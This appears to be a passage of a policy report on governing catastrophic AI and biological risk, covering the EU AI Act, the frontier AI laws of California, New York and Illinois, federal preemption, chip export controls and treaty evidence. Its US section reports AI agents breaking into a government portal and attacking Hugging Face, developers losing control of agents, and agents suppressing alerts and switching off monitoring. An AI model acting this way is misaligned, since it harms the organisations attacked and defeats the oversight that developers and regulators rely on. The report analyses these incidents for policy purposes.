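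They argue that the Act assumes a product whose risks stay fairly stable after release and whose makers and users have clearly separate roles. An agent can violate both assumptions. Suppose a small German firm builds a purchasing agent on an American model and gives it access to a customer's bank account and email. If the agent starts breaking into suppliers' computers, the cause might lie in the model, the German firm's software or the customer's instructions. The AI Office supervises the model, while a German authority supervises the agent. Each might need information from the other before it could act, and the agent could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

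The Omnibus removes this division when one company makes both the model and the agent, as OpenAI and Anthropic often do. The division remains for the many firms that build on another company's model.

### Whether Europe can bind foreign developers

The Act clearly covers any provider that puts a model on the European market, including those based abroad. The Union has no power to search an office in San Francisco or Hangzhou, so its practical leverage over foreign developers comes mainly from controlling their access to European customers. Major American companies have signed the code, reported incidents and answered questions. The Commission has sent requests to Chinese companies too.

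A developer can avoid much of this regulation by staying out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from European customers, citing regulatory uncertainty. Staying out is costly for a company with many European customers, but a model released elsewhere could still help someone cause a pandemic that reached Europe. If anyone can download a model's weights, an order to withdraw it would also come too late, since the Commission cannot retrieve the copies.

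The Act's effect on catastrophic risks depends mostly on whether it changes how companies build and test the models they release everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments. One is that companies can sell the same model worldwide and write extra documents for European regulators, so the rules have little effect elsewhere. The other is that most of the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second argument is stronger for tests before release and protection against theft, because a company needs to do these only once per model. It is weaker for monitoring users and restricting what they can do, which a company can vary by country.

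Political pressure may limit the Commission more than geography does. After it fined X in December 2025, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the platform law, from entering the country. Blocking a leading American model would affect far more money, and the Commission, which would make that decision, also negotiates trade with Washington. But the US government's resistance may not be constant. Virkkunen pointed out in November that several US states were investigating the July incidents too.

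## Frontier AI rules and chip export controls in the United States

Congress has never passed a law that sets safety duties for frontier AI developers, so American states have written their own. In December 2026 only California's is in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start to take effect in January 2027. The Trump administration has discouraged these state laws over the past year, but it has no federal statute that overrides them, and it has made voluntary agreements with developers instead. It does have strong legal powers over the advanced chips used to train AI models, which companies need its permission to export. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 of these chips to Chinese buyers.

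### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

All three laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European Union's threshold. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500m. The definitions are nearly identical, but deadlines, audits and penalties differ, according to a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

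| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or be badly hurt | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
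| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
| Supervising office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

In each state, only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the safety duties. The laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1bn in property damage, so the term covers events much smaller than a global disaster.

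The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on which the other two laws are partly modelled, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, what they do about them and how they protect unreleased models from theft. The law sets no safety standard of its own. The attorney general can seek a fine if a developer doesn't follow its framework, so precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

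The fines are small. A $1m penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have the heavier duties, whereas the European Union can fine a developer 3% of turnover. Earlier versions of the state laws set higher fines. Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* reports that New York's legislature had approved fines of $10m and $30m before the governor negotiated them down. California's maximum also fell from $10m to $1m, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

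New York may have the most adaptable law. Its new office can write regulations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York and Illinois will also charge developers fees to pay for supervision. California's SB 53 has no such fee, so supervision there depends on the ordinary state budget.

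Under all three laws, the state mostly learns what the developer chooses to report, and the Illinois audits should help with this weakness. An auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer. However, the developer picks and pays the auditor, and the audit tests whether the developer has complied with the Act, not whether its models are safe. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified firms, because financial auditors seldom understand AI safety and AI safety researchers seldom have audit experience. Lawyers also disagree about whether the developer must send the state a redacted report. Latham & Watkins think it must, but Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, read the Act as requiring a copy only on request.

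### An incident that nobody had to report

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least a month later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after that. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have shortened the delay in notifying the government but not the delay in discovering the entry.

SB 53 probably would not have required a report at all. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

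- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

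Reading private government data fits none of the first three unless the consequences are very serious. The fourth would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI, and lawyers could dispute whether the intrusion raised the risk of a catastrophe. Even when an incident is reportable, the company reports it to California's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 does not require the company to tell the victim.

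Without a narrow definition of reportable incidents, an emergency office may overlook a serious report among thousands about trivial misbehaviour. But near misses are most of the evidence a regulator will ever get about a rare disaster, and California's definition excludes many of them.

OpenAI itself has asked for a broader law. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover an intrusion like the Australian one, but it would depend on effective monitoring. OpenAI disclosed in October that some of its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off.

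Employees are another source of information. SB 53 adds protections for those who report serious dangers, but only if their job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that this leaves out contractors, outside auditors and many well-informed employees. An engineer who noticed the agent's traffic by chance might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

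### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from the company's own reports, and most of the incidents are not confirmed cyberattacks.

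Both claims in the lawsuit are based on general state law rather than SB 53. The first is that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair and deceptive business practices, partly by misleading the public about its safety measures. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

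The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, though the state may count violations differently. The other remedies could matter far more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from risky ones. Such an order would work like preventive regulation for one company, with a judge in place of an expert agency.

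Bonta could bring the case only because an incident had become public. His office said it still did not know the full scale of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has cooperated. The lawsuit gives the state more ways to obtain documents, but it may take years, and the models will have changed by then.

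### Federal pressure without a statute

Congress has twice declined to block state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. That November, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill, and 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed it in a letter (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

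President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can dismiss after *Trump v. Slaughter*, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat state laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever they conflict with federal regulation.

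These measures have doubtful legal force. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but an executive order can do so only if the Constitution or Congress has given the president power over the subject. The task force must therefore persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. It could argue that state AI laws place too heavy a burden on trade between states. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to a California law on pork, most of which came from farms in other states.

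A policy statement from the trade commission is even weaker, because it explains how the agency reads the law without creating new law. After *Loper Bright*, judges do not have to accept the agency's reading. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Defenders of the order can fairly reply that the president may direct his own lawyers to bring cases, though the courts will decide whether those cases succeed.

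xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before a court had decided either case, the state replaced the Act with a weaker law that mainly requires giving people notice. The pressure may have worked, since defending a law against the federal government is expensive and the broadband money gave states another reason to compromise, though Colorado may also have had other reasons.

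The administration may be able to stop a state AI bill just by objecting to it, as a case in Utah suggests. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work for Google, introduced HB 286, a bill much like California's law. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and allowed employees who exposed problems to sue over retaliation. A House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, though no federal law prevented Utah from passing it. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in 2027, when he will be a state senator.

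### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have tried to write the federal statute that the order lacks. Their first draft, published in June 2026, would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models but let them regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general keep some power to enforce the new standards.

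The draft was stricter in several respects than the laws it would have displaced. Large developers would have needed an independent audit every six months, and fines could have reached $1m per violation per day. The draft would also have given $300m over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already works with leading laboratories on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

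Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group ARI, said the draft would turn the present minimum into "a federal ceiling". He worried that a state could not respond if the technology changed or the federal agency did its job badly. The draft's expiry date was another problem because its audit and transparency duties would also have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them.

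The draft was later split into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July, contains the rules on catastrophic risk. Developers would have to publish information about their most capable models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the state laws. State rules that protect children or apply to businesses generally would remain in force.

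On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal standard but leave stricter ones in force. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the bill would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

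A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, is hard to apply when a state law is stricter in some ways and weaker in others. Suppose federal law required an annual audit and incident reports within 72 hours, while a state required two audits a year but allowed 15 days for reports. Congress would have to specify whether to compare whole laws or individual provisions, and who makes the comparison. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to contest every state fine.

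### One national standard or several state ones

The strongest reason for a single federal law is that the danger is national. An AI-designed pathogen or a cyberattack on the power grid would affect more than one state, and a federal agency could use classified intelligence that a state emergency office would not have. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

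Industry groups argue for preemption mainly on grounds of cost. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warns that conflicting state rules burden small firms most. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600bn by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that $561bn of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association assumed preemption would bring. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which frontier rules are a small part.

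The argument that complying with different state laws is too costly is weak for frontier safety. Small firms are exempt from the heavier duties, and a company can meet different deadlines by following the shortest one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because the leading developers will release their models in all three states. The cost argument would be somewhat stronger if other states adopted contradictory duties, for example if one state required a company to publish security details that another required it to keep secret.

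Supporters of state laws see them as experiments. Illinois has added audits to a design borrowed from California and New York, and Congress can see how the audits work before copying them. States can learn whether auditors are available, what audits cost and whether 72 hours is long enough to write a useful report. They can learn much less about whether the rules prevent catastrophes, because most states will have no catastrophes whatever laws they pass.

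A better reason to keep state laws is that Congress may not repair a bad federal one, just as it has failed for decades to amend the Clean Air Act. If a federal statute displaced state laws and a hostile administration then refused to enforce it, nobody would be left to act. The federal government's capacity to carry out AI rules is also uncertain. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) cites a review of public records in which fewer than 40% of 45 earlier federal AI requirements could be confirmed as carried out. The true share may be higher, since agencies do not publish everything they do.

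A federal minimum with state enforcement would keep most of the advantages of both federal and state regulation. It would apply nationwide, and state attorneys general could still act if the federal government did not. Companies would have to accept that some states might set stricter rules, which many of them want federal preemption to prevent.

### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026. From January their committee chairs can call hearings and subpoena AI companies and federal officials, which could give Congress some of the information that no regulator now collects. Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments, and gained the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. On 18 November California published recommendations for further laws, including safety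 standards, continuing oversight and emergency powers, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

Trump can still veto any bill until January 2029. If every Democrat voted to override him, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats before a bill could reach the president. The executive order and its task force also remain. Like the gene synthesis bills, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if the old Congress does not pass it by January.

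*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People close to the negotiations are not optimistic, however. At a debate on 1 December, described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), neither Fiefia nor the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some progress but doubted that it would go far.

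### Voluntary commitments

The federal government has relied on the companies' consent instead of a statute. An executive order of June 2026 set up federal agency reviews of new frontier models, but companies decide whether to take part. On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, with OpenAI's president, signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that commits them to "robust internal controls". The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

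Anthropic had shown in February how easily a company can withdraw such a commitment. It had promised to pause development of its models if it could not make them adequately safe, but it rewrote its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is understandable, since one developer's pause may do little good if less careful rivals carry on. But the pledge mattered most when competition discouraged pausing, and only a rule that also binds rivals removes that problem.

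Voluntary measures can still be useful because companies can adopt them quickly. On 4 September the legislators who wrote the three state laws asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a joint limit on the pace of development, with independent verification. They said in a statement quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) that AI would probably advance faster than "the current speed of government action", but added that the pact should not replace laws.

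A public promise can also acquire some legal force. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, unless the statements are made in good faith. In its case against OpenAI, California argues that the company's assurances about safety were deceptive marketing. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it does not stop them from openly withdrawing one, as Anthropic did.

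### How chip export controls work

The federal government has much firmer authority over chips. Under a 2018 statute, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, can require a licence to send sensitive goods to particular countries or customers. Since October 2022 it has required one to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The exporter names the buyer and the intended use, other departments can comment, and the bureau approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and exporters need a licence to send them goods that others can buy freely. A person who deliberately breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, a far heavier penalty than any in the state AI laws.

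The controls are meant to slow China's military and AI development. It is disputed whether they reduce catastrophic risk. They may limit how many actors can train the most dangerous models, but they may also intensify the kind of rivalry that Bostrom describes in his Type-2a vulnerability. They are still a useful test of enforcement, because chips are countable physical objects and only a few companies design the best ones. The ozone treaty had a similar advantage because few companies produced the chemicals it restricted.

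Export controls are hard to enforce once a chip leaves the United States. A buyer in Singapore or Malaysia can resell a server, and a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars is small enough to carry in a suitcase. In 2024 the bureau had fewer than 600 employees to cover every kind of controlled product. Its officers abroad visit buyers to check that goods are where they should be, but a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia while smuggling through the region was becoming a major concern.

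Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range is evidence that the government has little information about the smuggling.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, raised doubts about independence as well as staffing. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents spent months investigating suspected smuggling by Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. Commerce then handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and the sequence alone does not prove that Nvidia influenced the decision. On 23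 November 2026, about a year after the handover, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List.

### The reversal on H200 sales

Smuggling matters less if the government approves the sales itself. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and help pay for Nvidia's research, while a ban encourages China to build its own chip industry. Critics answer that Chinese developers are short of computing power now, regardless of what China's chip industry may produce later.

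The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, a Republican, released the licensing records on 19 November 2026. They show that by 11 May Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, over six times the middle estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had been delivered by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China. The comparison with smuggling is rough, because the chips differ in power and approved chips may never be delivered. But it suggests a change of policy in Washington could matter more than a large improvement in the policing of smuggling.

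The bureau did not need new powers from Congress to reverse its policy, because a licensing law lets officials approve exports as well as deny them. That discretion is useful when technology or diplomacy changes, but it also means the control lasts only as long as the president supports it. A company with access to the president therefore has good reason to spend money on lobbying.

On 16 November Commerce issued an interim rule to deal with a different gap. Chinese developers could use restricted chips without importing them by renting computing power in data centres outside China. Controlling this requires cloud companies to know who their customers are and what they are training, which is harder than checking a shipment because a developer can hide behind a subsidiary or split its work among several providers.

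Members of both parties now want Congress to limit the administration's discretion. As of early December they were trying to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, with support from both the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader of the House. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. A president would find a statutory ban much harder to reverse, but enforcement would still depend on the same small bureau to find violations. Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, which could give the bureau information that its officers have struggled to collect.

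## Whether to regulate first or strengthen institutions first

Congress could pass a ban on chip sales to China within weeks, but the bureau that enforces it would need years to hire and train enough inspectors. Other rules meant to reduce catastrophic risks can also be passed faster than institutions can prepare to enforce them. Campaigners and legislators have limited time and political support, which they can use to get a rule passed or to improve the bodies that would apply it. A single case cannot show which should come first, because it involves a particular danger and particular institutions. Studies that compare dozens of treaties or countries help somewhat, although none includes a global catastrophe.

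### What treaties achieve on average

The broadest statistical evidence on treaties comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that tried to measure a treaty's effects. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, and these covered 53 treaties. Because the studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A value above about 2 means chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

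Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few were associated with worse outcomes. For example, child labour tended to rise after countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, although almost every country has ratified it, so researchers have few non-members for comparison. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

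Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that enforcement meant a specific penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by a handful of countries did better than those with hundreds of signatories, perhaps because negotiators in large forums weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

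These results fit Downs and his colleagues' argument that demanding agreements need punishments. They do not show that adding a penalty to the Biological Weapons Convention would make it work, because governments choose whether to accept enforcement, and those that accept it may already have meant to comply. The same problem affects another finding, that treaties seemed to have larger effects when researchers measured from signing rather than ratification. Poirier and Hoffman infer that the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave, but governments may also sign when they have already decided to change course.

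The method has limits that matter for catastrophic risks. A Z-statistic measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not how much good the effect did, so a treaty that prevented one nuclear war could score zero. The review covered only treaties with more than two parties, so it excluded New START and the other agreements between Washington and Moscow. An average for environmental treaties can also hide a success as large as the phase-out of CFCs.

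### Disasters, COVID-19 and the quality of government

Research on natural disasters avoids one of these problems, because earthquakes strike whether or not a government has prepared for them. Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, compared 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had at least as many disasters as poor ones, but fewer of their people died. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

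*State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021), a review of later work, reaches a similar conclusion and explains how government could matter. A flood wall protects everyone behind it whether or not they paid, so private companies have little reason to build one. A country needs only one early-warning system, which makes it a natural monopoly. Insurance makes rebuilding easier, but insurers need courts that enforce contracts. Corruption makes countries more vulnerable. In data for 135 countries from 1980 to 2020, more corrupt countries lost a larger share of their people to disasters, and the pattern was strongest in the developing world.

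Evidence from the pandemic is a stronger challenge to the case for building state capacity first. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared infections and deaths in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. The study adjusted infection rates for conditions that governments could not easily change, such as altitude, season, population density and income. It then tested 28 indicators one at a time, including official scores for pandemic preparedness, health spending and the quality of government.

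The preparedness scores did not predict which countries had fewer infections or a lower death rate among the infected. Neither did government effectiveness, state fragility or democracy. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all had low preparedness scores and low adjusted infection rates. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and each other, and where there was less corruption. If the link with trust is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13% of infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40%.

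Bollyky and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to identify causes, and about 60% of the variation in infections remained unexplained. Their adjustment for income may also have hidden some of the benefit of a capable state, because rich countries usually have more effective governments. Weak states are likely to count infections and deaths badly. The researchers corrected for this with a model, but the correction is least certain where the records are worst. The study is therefore better evidence against the preparedness scores than against the value of state capacity.

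The two bodies of evidence may differ because they concern different tasks. A government can build a flood wall without much help from the public, whereas slowing COVID-19 required millions of people to stay at home, wear masks and accept a vaccine. Like building a flood wall, preventing a catastrophe often requires relatively little public help. For example, keeping a dangerous virus inside a laboratory depends on a few hundred people, and public trust matters much less unless the virus escapes.

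None of these studies can measure what prevents an event that has never happened. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war between great powers was 1% a year without arms control and 0.5% with it. The chance of eighty years without such a war would be 45% in the first case (0.99^80) and 67% in the second. The long peace is only about one and a half times as likely in the second case, so it is weak evidence that arms control halved the risk. Researchers can instead measure intermediate results, such as missiles dismantled or thefts detected, but they then need a separate argument that these lower the risk.

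### The case for writing rules first

The simplest reason to regulate first is that institutional reform can take decades, and nobody knows how soon a new technology will become dangerous. Waiting for good institutions may also get the order wrong, because governments often create an agency to carry out a law they have already passed. Three years after the Montreal Protocol was agreed, its parties set up the fund that paid for most of the work in poorer countries. The European Union set up its AI Office only when the AI Act was about to become law.

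A law does not always lead to an agency that can enforce it. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate after more than fifty years, perhaps because, unlike the ozone treaty, it gave its parties no routine work that needed a staff.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make another argument for acting now in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They think governments could justify far more prevention with the cost-benefit analysis they already use, without first giving future generations a voice. US agencies commonly treat a safety measure as worthwhile if it costs less than about $10m for each death it prevents. Shulman and Thornley describe a package of measures that would cost under $400bn over a decade and, in their judgement, lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Among the 340 million people in the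 US, that would prevent 340,000 deaths in expectation, at about $1.2m each. The package would still meet the $10m threshold if it were only an eighth as effective as they estimate, without counting any benefit to foreigners or future generations.

The weak point in the argument is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which is an informed guess about events with no track record. The argument also depends on somebody competent spending the money. It supports stronger institutions as well as it supports rules, since a government could also use it to justify paying for inspectors. It mainly shows that politicians do not need unusual moral views to support either.

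Whether the order matters depends on whether an early rule hinders later reform. Suppose a danger carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and a rule would cut that risk to 0.6% under present institutions and to 0.2% after ten years of reform.

| Approach | Chance of catastrophe over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Reform for ten years, then pass the rule | 11% | 15% |
| Pass the rule now, and never reform | 11% | 21% |
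| Pass the rule now and reform over the same ten years | 8% | 11% |

On these invented figures, passing the rule at once is better unless it prevents the reform entirely. That could happen if politicians treat the new law as proof that they have dealt with the problem, or if regulated companies adapt to a weak agency and then defend it. A reformer who expects this has good reason to delay the rule until after the reform, especially if the danger will last for many decades. If working on the rule would only delay the reform by a year or two, waiting does more harm than good.

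### The case for reforming institutions first

Tyler John and William MacAskill argued in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021) that the incentives behind legislation are the underlying problem. Officials know little about distant effects, most people care more about the near future, and elections reward quick results. A legislature with these habits will write weak rules for slow or unlikely dangers and abandon them when they become expensive. The two philosophers proposed four remedies:

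- research bodies inside government that study long-term trends and keep a record of past forecasts;
- posterity impact assessments, which would make officials describe a proposal's effects on future generations;
- futures assemblies, in which citizens chosen by lot would deliberate on behalf of people not yet born;
- a house of the legislature with a mandate to represent future generations.

The first two would be easy to adopt but also easy to ignore. The United States has required environmental impact statements since 1970, but an agency may still go ahead with a project after honestly describing the damage it would do. A house that could block legislation would be much harder to ignore, but present voters would have to agree to give it that power.

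Critics doubt that such bodies would survive once they began to change decisions, and some past cases support this view. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 with the right to comment on bills and ask for time to do so. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him. Hungary appointed a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008 and merged the post into its general ombudsman's office a few years later. Wales has kept its commissioner since 2016, and public bodies there must give reasons if they reject the commissioner's recommendations. The commissioner cannot overrule them, which may be why the post has lasted.

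Representatives of future generations would also be hard to hold accountable, because people in 2150 cannot vote out a politician who neglects them today. A member of a futures assembly might sincerely mistake personal opinions about energy or religion for the interests of the unborn. This problem is smaller for catastrophes than for most subjects, because people in 2150 would presumably want to exist and to inherit a working society.

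A more practical objection is that these reforms would correct a fault that was not always the main cause of regulatory failure. Japan's nuclear regulator failed because it was too close to the industry, not because it undervalued people in the distant future. Loosening those ties was less ambitious than creating a new house of parliament, and Japan began doing so within two years of the accident.

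### Whether the main gap lies between states

Neither approach helps much if the danger comes from a country that refuses to take part. Some writers therefore think the main problem is that no authority can bind states. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky takes this position in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published on the forum LessWrong in April 2026. He believes AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone, because developers would not know how to control it and could not learn by trial and error. Many researchers reject that premise, but his argument about law is worth considering separately.

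He points out that partial restraint reduces some risks but not others. Stopping one coal plant leaves slightly less carbon dioxide in the air, but he argues that stopping one AI company would achieve almost nothing, because rivals would buy its chips and hire its staff. Shutting down 5% of AI research would, in his view, only delay the same disaster slightly. A law would have to apply everywhere, so he proposes a treaty that would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

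This differs from the earlier example of twenty independent actors, where careful behaviour by eighteen removed most of the danger because nobody took over the risky work they gave up. How much a national AI law can achieve depends largely on how fully others would replace the work it stops.

Yudkowsky accepts that his treaty would rest on force, but wants the force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Governments would announce in advance that they would destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed, even in a nuclear-armed country such as North Korea. He thinks a clear warning would make an attack less likely to be needed. He also rejects private violence against AI companies, because it would frighten the public and research would continue elsewhere.

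Critics answer that powerful states break treaties when they want to, as Russia did with the Budapest Memorandum and the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons. They add that governments saw nuclear war as a disaster for both sides, whereas many now think the first country to build superhuman AI will win. Developers might also evade controls on specialised chips by spreading the work over ordinary processors or finding more efficient methods. If only careful countries complied, the treaty could leave secret programmes in the lead.

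These are strong objections to relying on signatures, but a treaty can help even if it can be evaded. North Korea joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1985 and did not test a bomb until 2006. Those years were valuable even though the treaty eventually failed. Anyone evading a treaty by using ordinary processors might need so many that the site would be conspicuous. The most serious objection is about how governments see the race, because a government that expects to win has little reason to sign, and no inspection system can give it one.

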